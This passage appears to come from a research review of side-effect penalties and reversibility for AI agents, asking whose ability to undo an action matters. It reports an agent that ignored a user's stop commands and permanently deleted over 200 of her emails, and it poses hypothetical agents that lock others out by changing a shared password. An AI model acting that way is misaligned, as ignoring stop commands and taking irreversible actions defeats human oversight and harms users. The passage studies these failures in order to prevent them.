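Recent work on language-model agents mostly keeps the idea of a side-effect penalty without calculating reachability. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the strength of the penalty according to observed failures. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours that may harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced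 the share of requests granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Another approach is a written specification, such as the one in *SIGMA* (2026), under which a model should accept a worse expected outcome to reduce the risk of irreversible harm. Such a rule needs no list of states, but the model has to judge for itself what is irreversible.

### Whose ability to undo?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the agent can still do, but other people's ability to undo an action can be quite different from the agent's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation and the future-task method on these grounds, because the futures they protect are the agent's own options.

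Suppose an agent changes the password to a shared account and keeps the only copy. It can change the password back at any time, so judged by its own ability to return, it has done almost nothing irreversible, even though everyone else is locked out. An agent may also be unable to undo something that a person could easily reverse. When Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm knocked a cube out of reach, the arm could not get it back, but a person could put it back.

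In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) studied a case like the password example. Two simulated agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. While the first agent carries the key, it can return it at any time, but the second agent can't get in. An agent that considers only its own reward eventually leaves with the key.

| What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
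|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, which saves the second agent 90. The first agent therefore returns it if it weights the second agent's reward at more than 1/90 of its own. This remedy requires some knowledge of what others want and can do, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how an agent could get this knowledge. It also requires a way of weighing people against each other. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) warns that an agent that increases one person's control over the environment may reduce a bystander's.

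Definitions for software agents differ on this point too. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an external change as a side effect unless the agent alone can reverse it within agreed limits on time and cost. These limits address slow returns, but the changed password would not count as a side effect if the agent could restore the old one within them.

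People also need to be able to intervene in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that began deleting a user's emails and ignored the commands to stop that she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. If the agent had kept copies, it could have restored the emails, but she would have had to rely on an agent that had ignored her commands.

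Even when the agent can undo a change, doing so may harm people who have come to rely on it. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns of this danger for changes made long ago. If an agent moves a bus stop and then moves it back two years later, it restores the original route, but some passengers may have chosen their homes because of the new stop.
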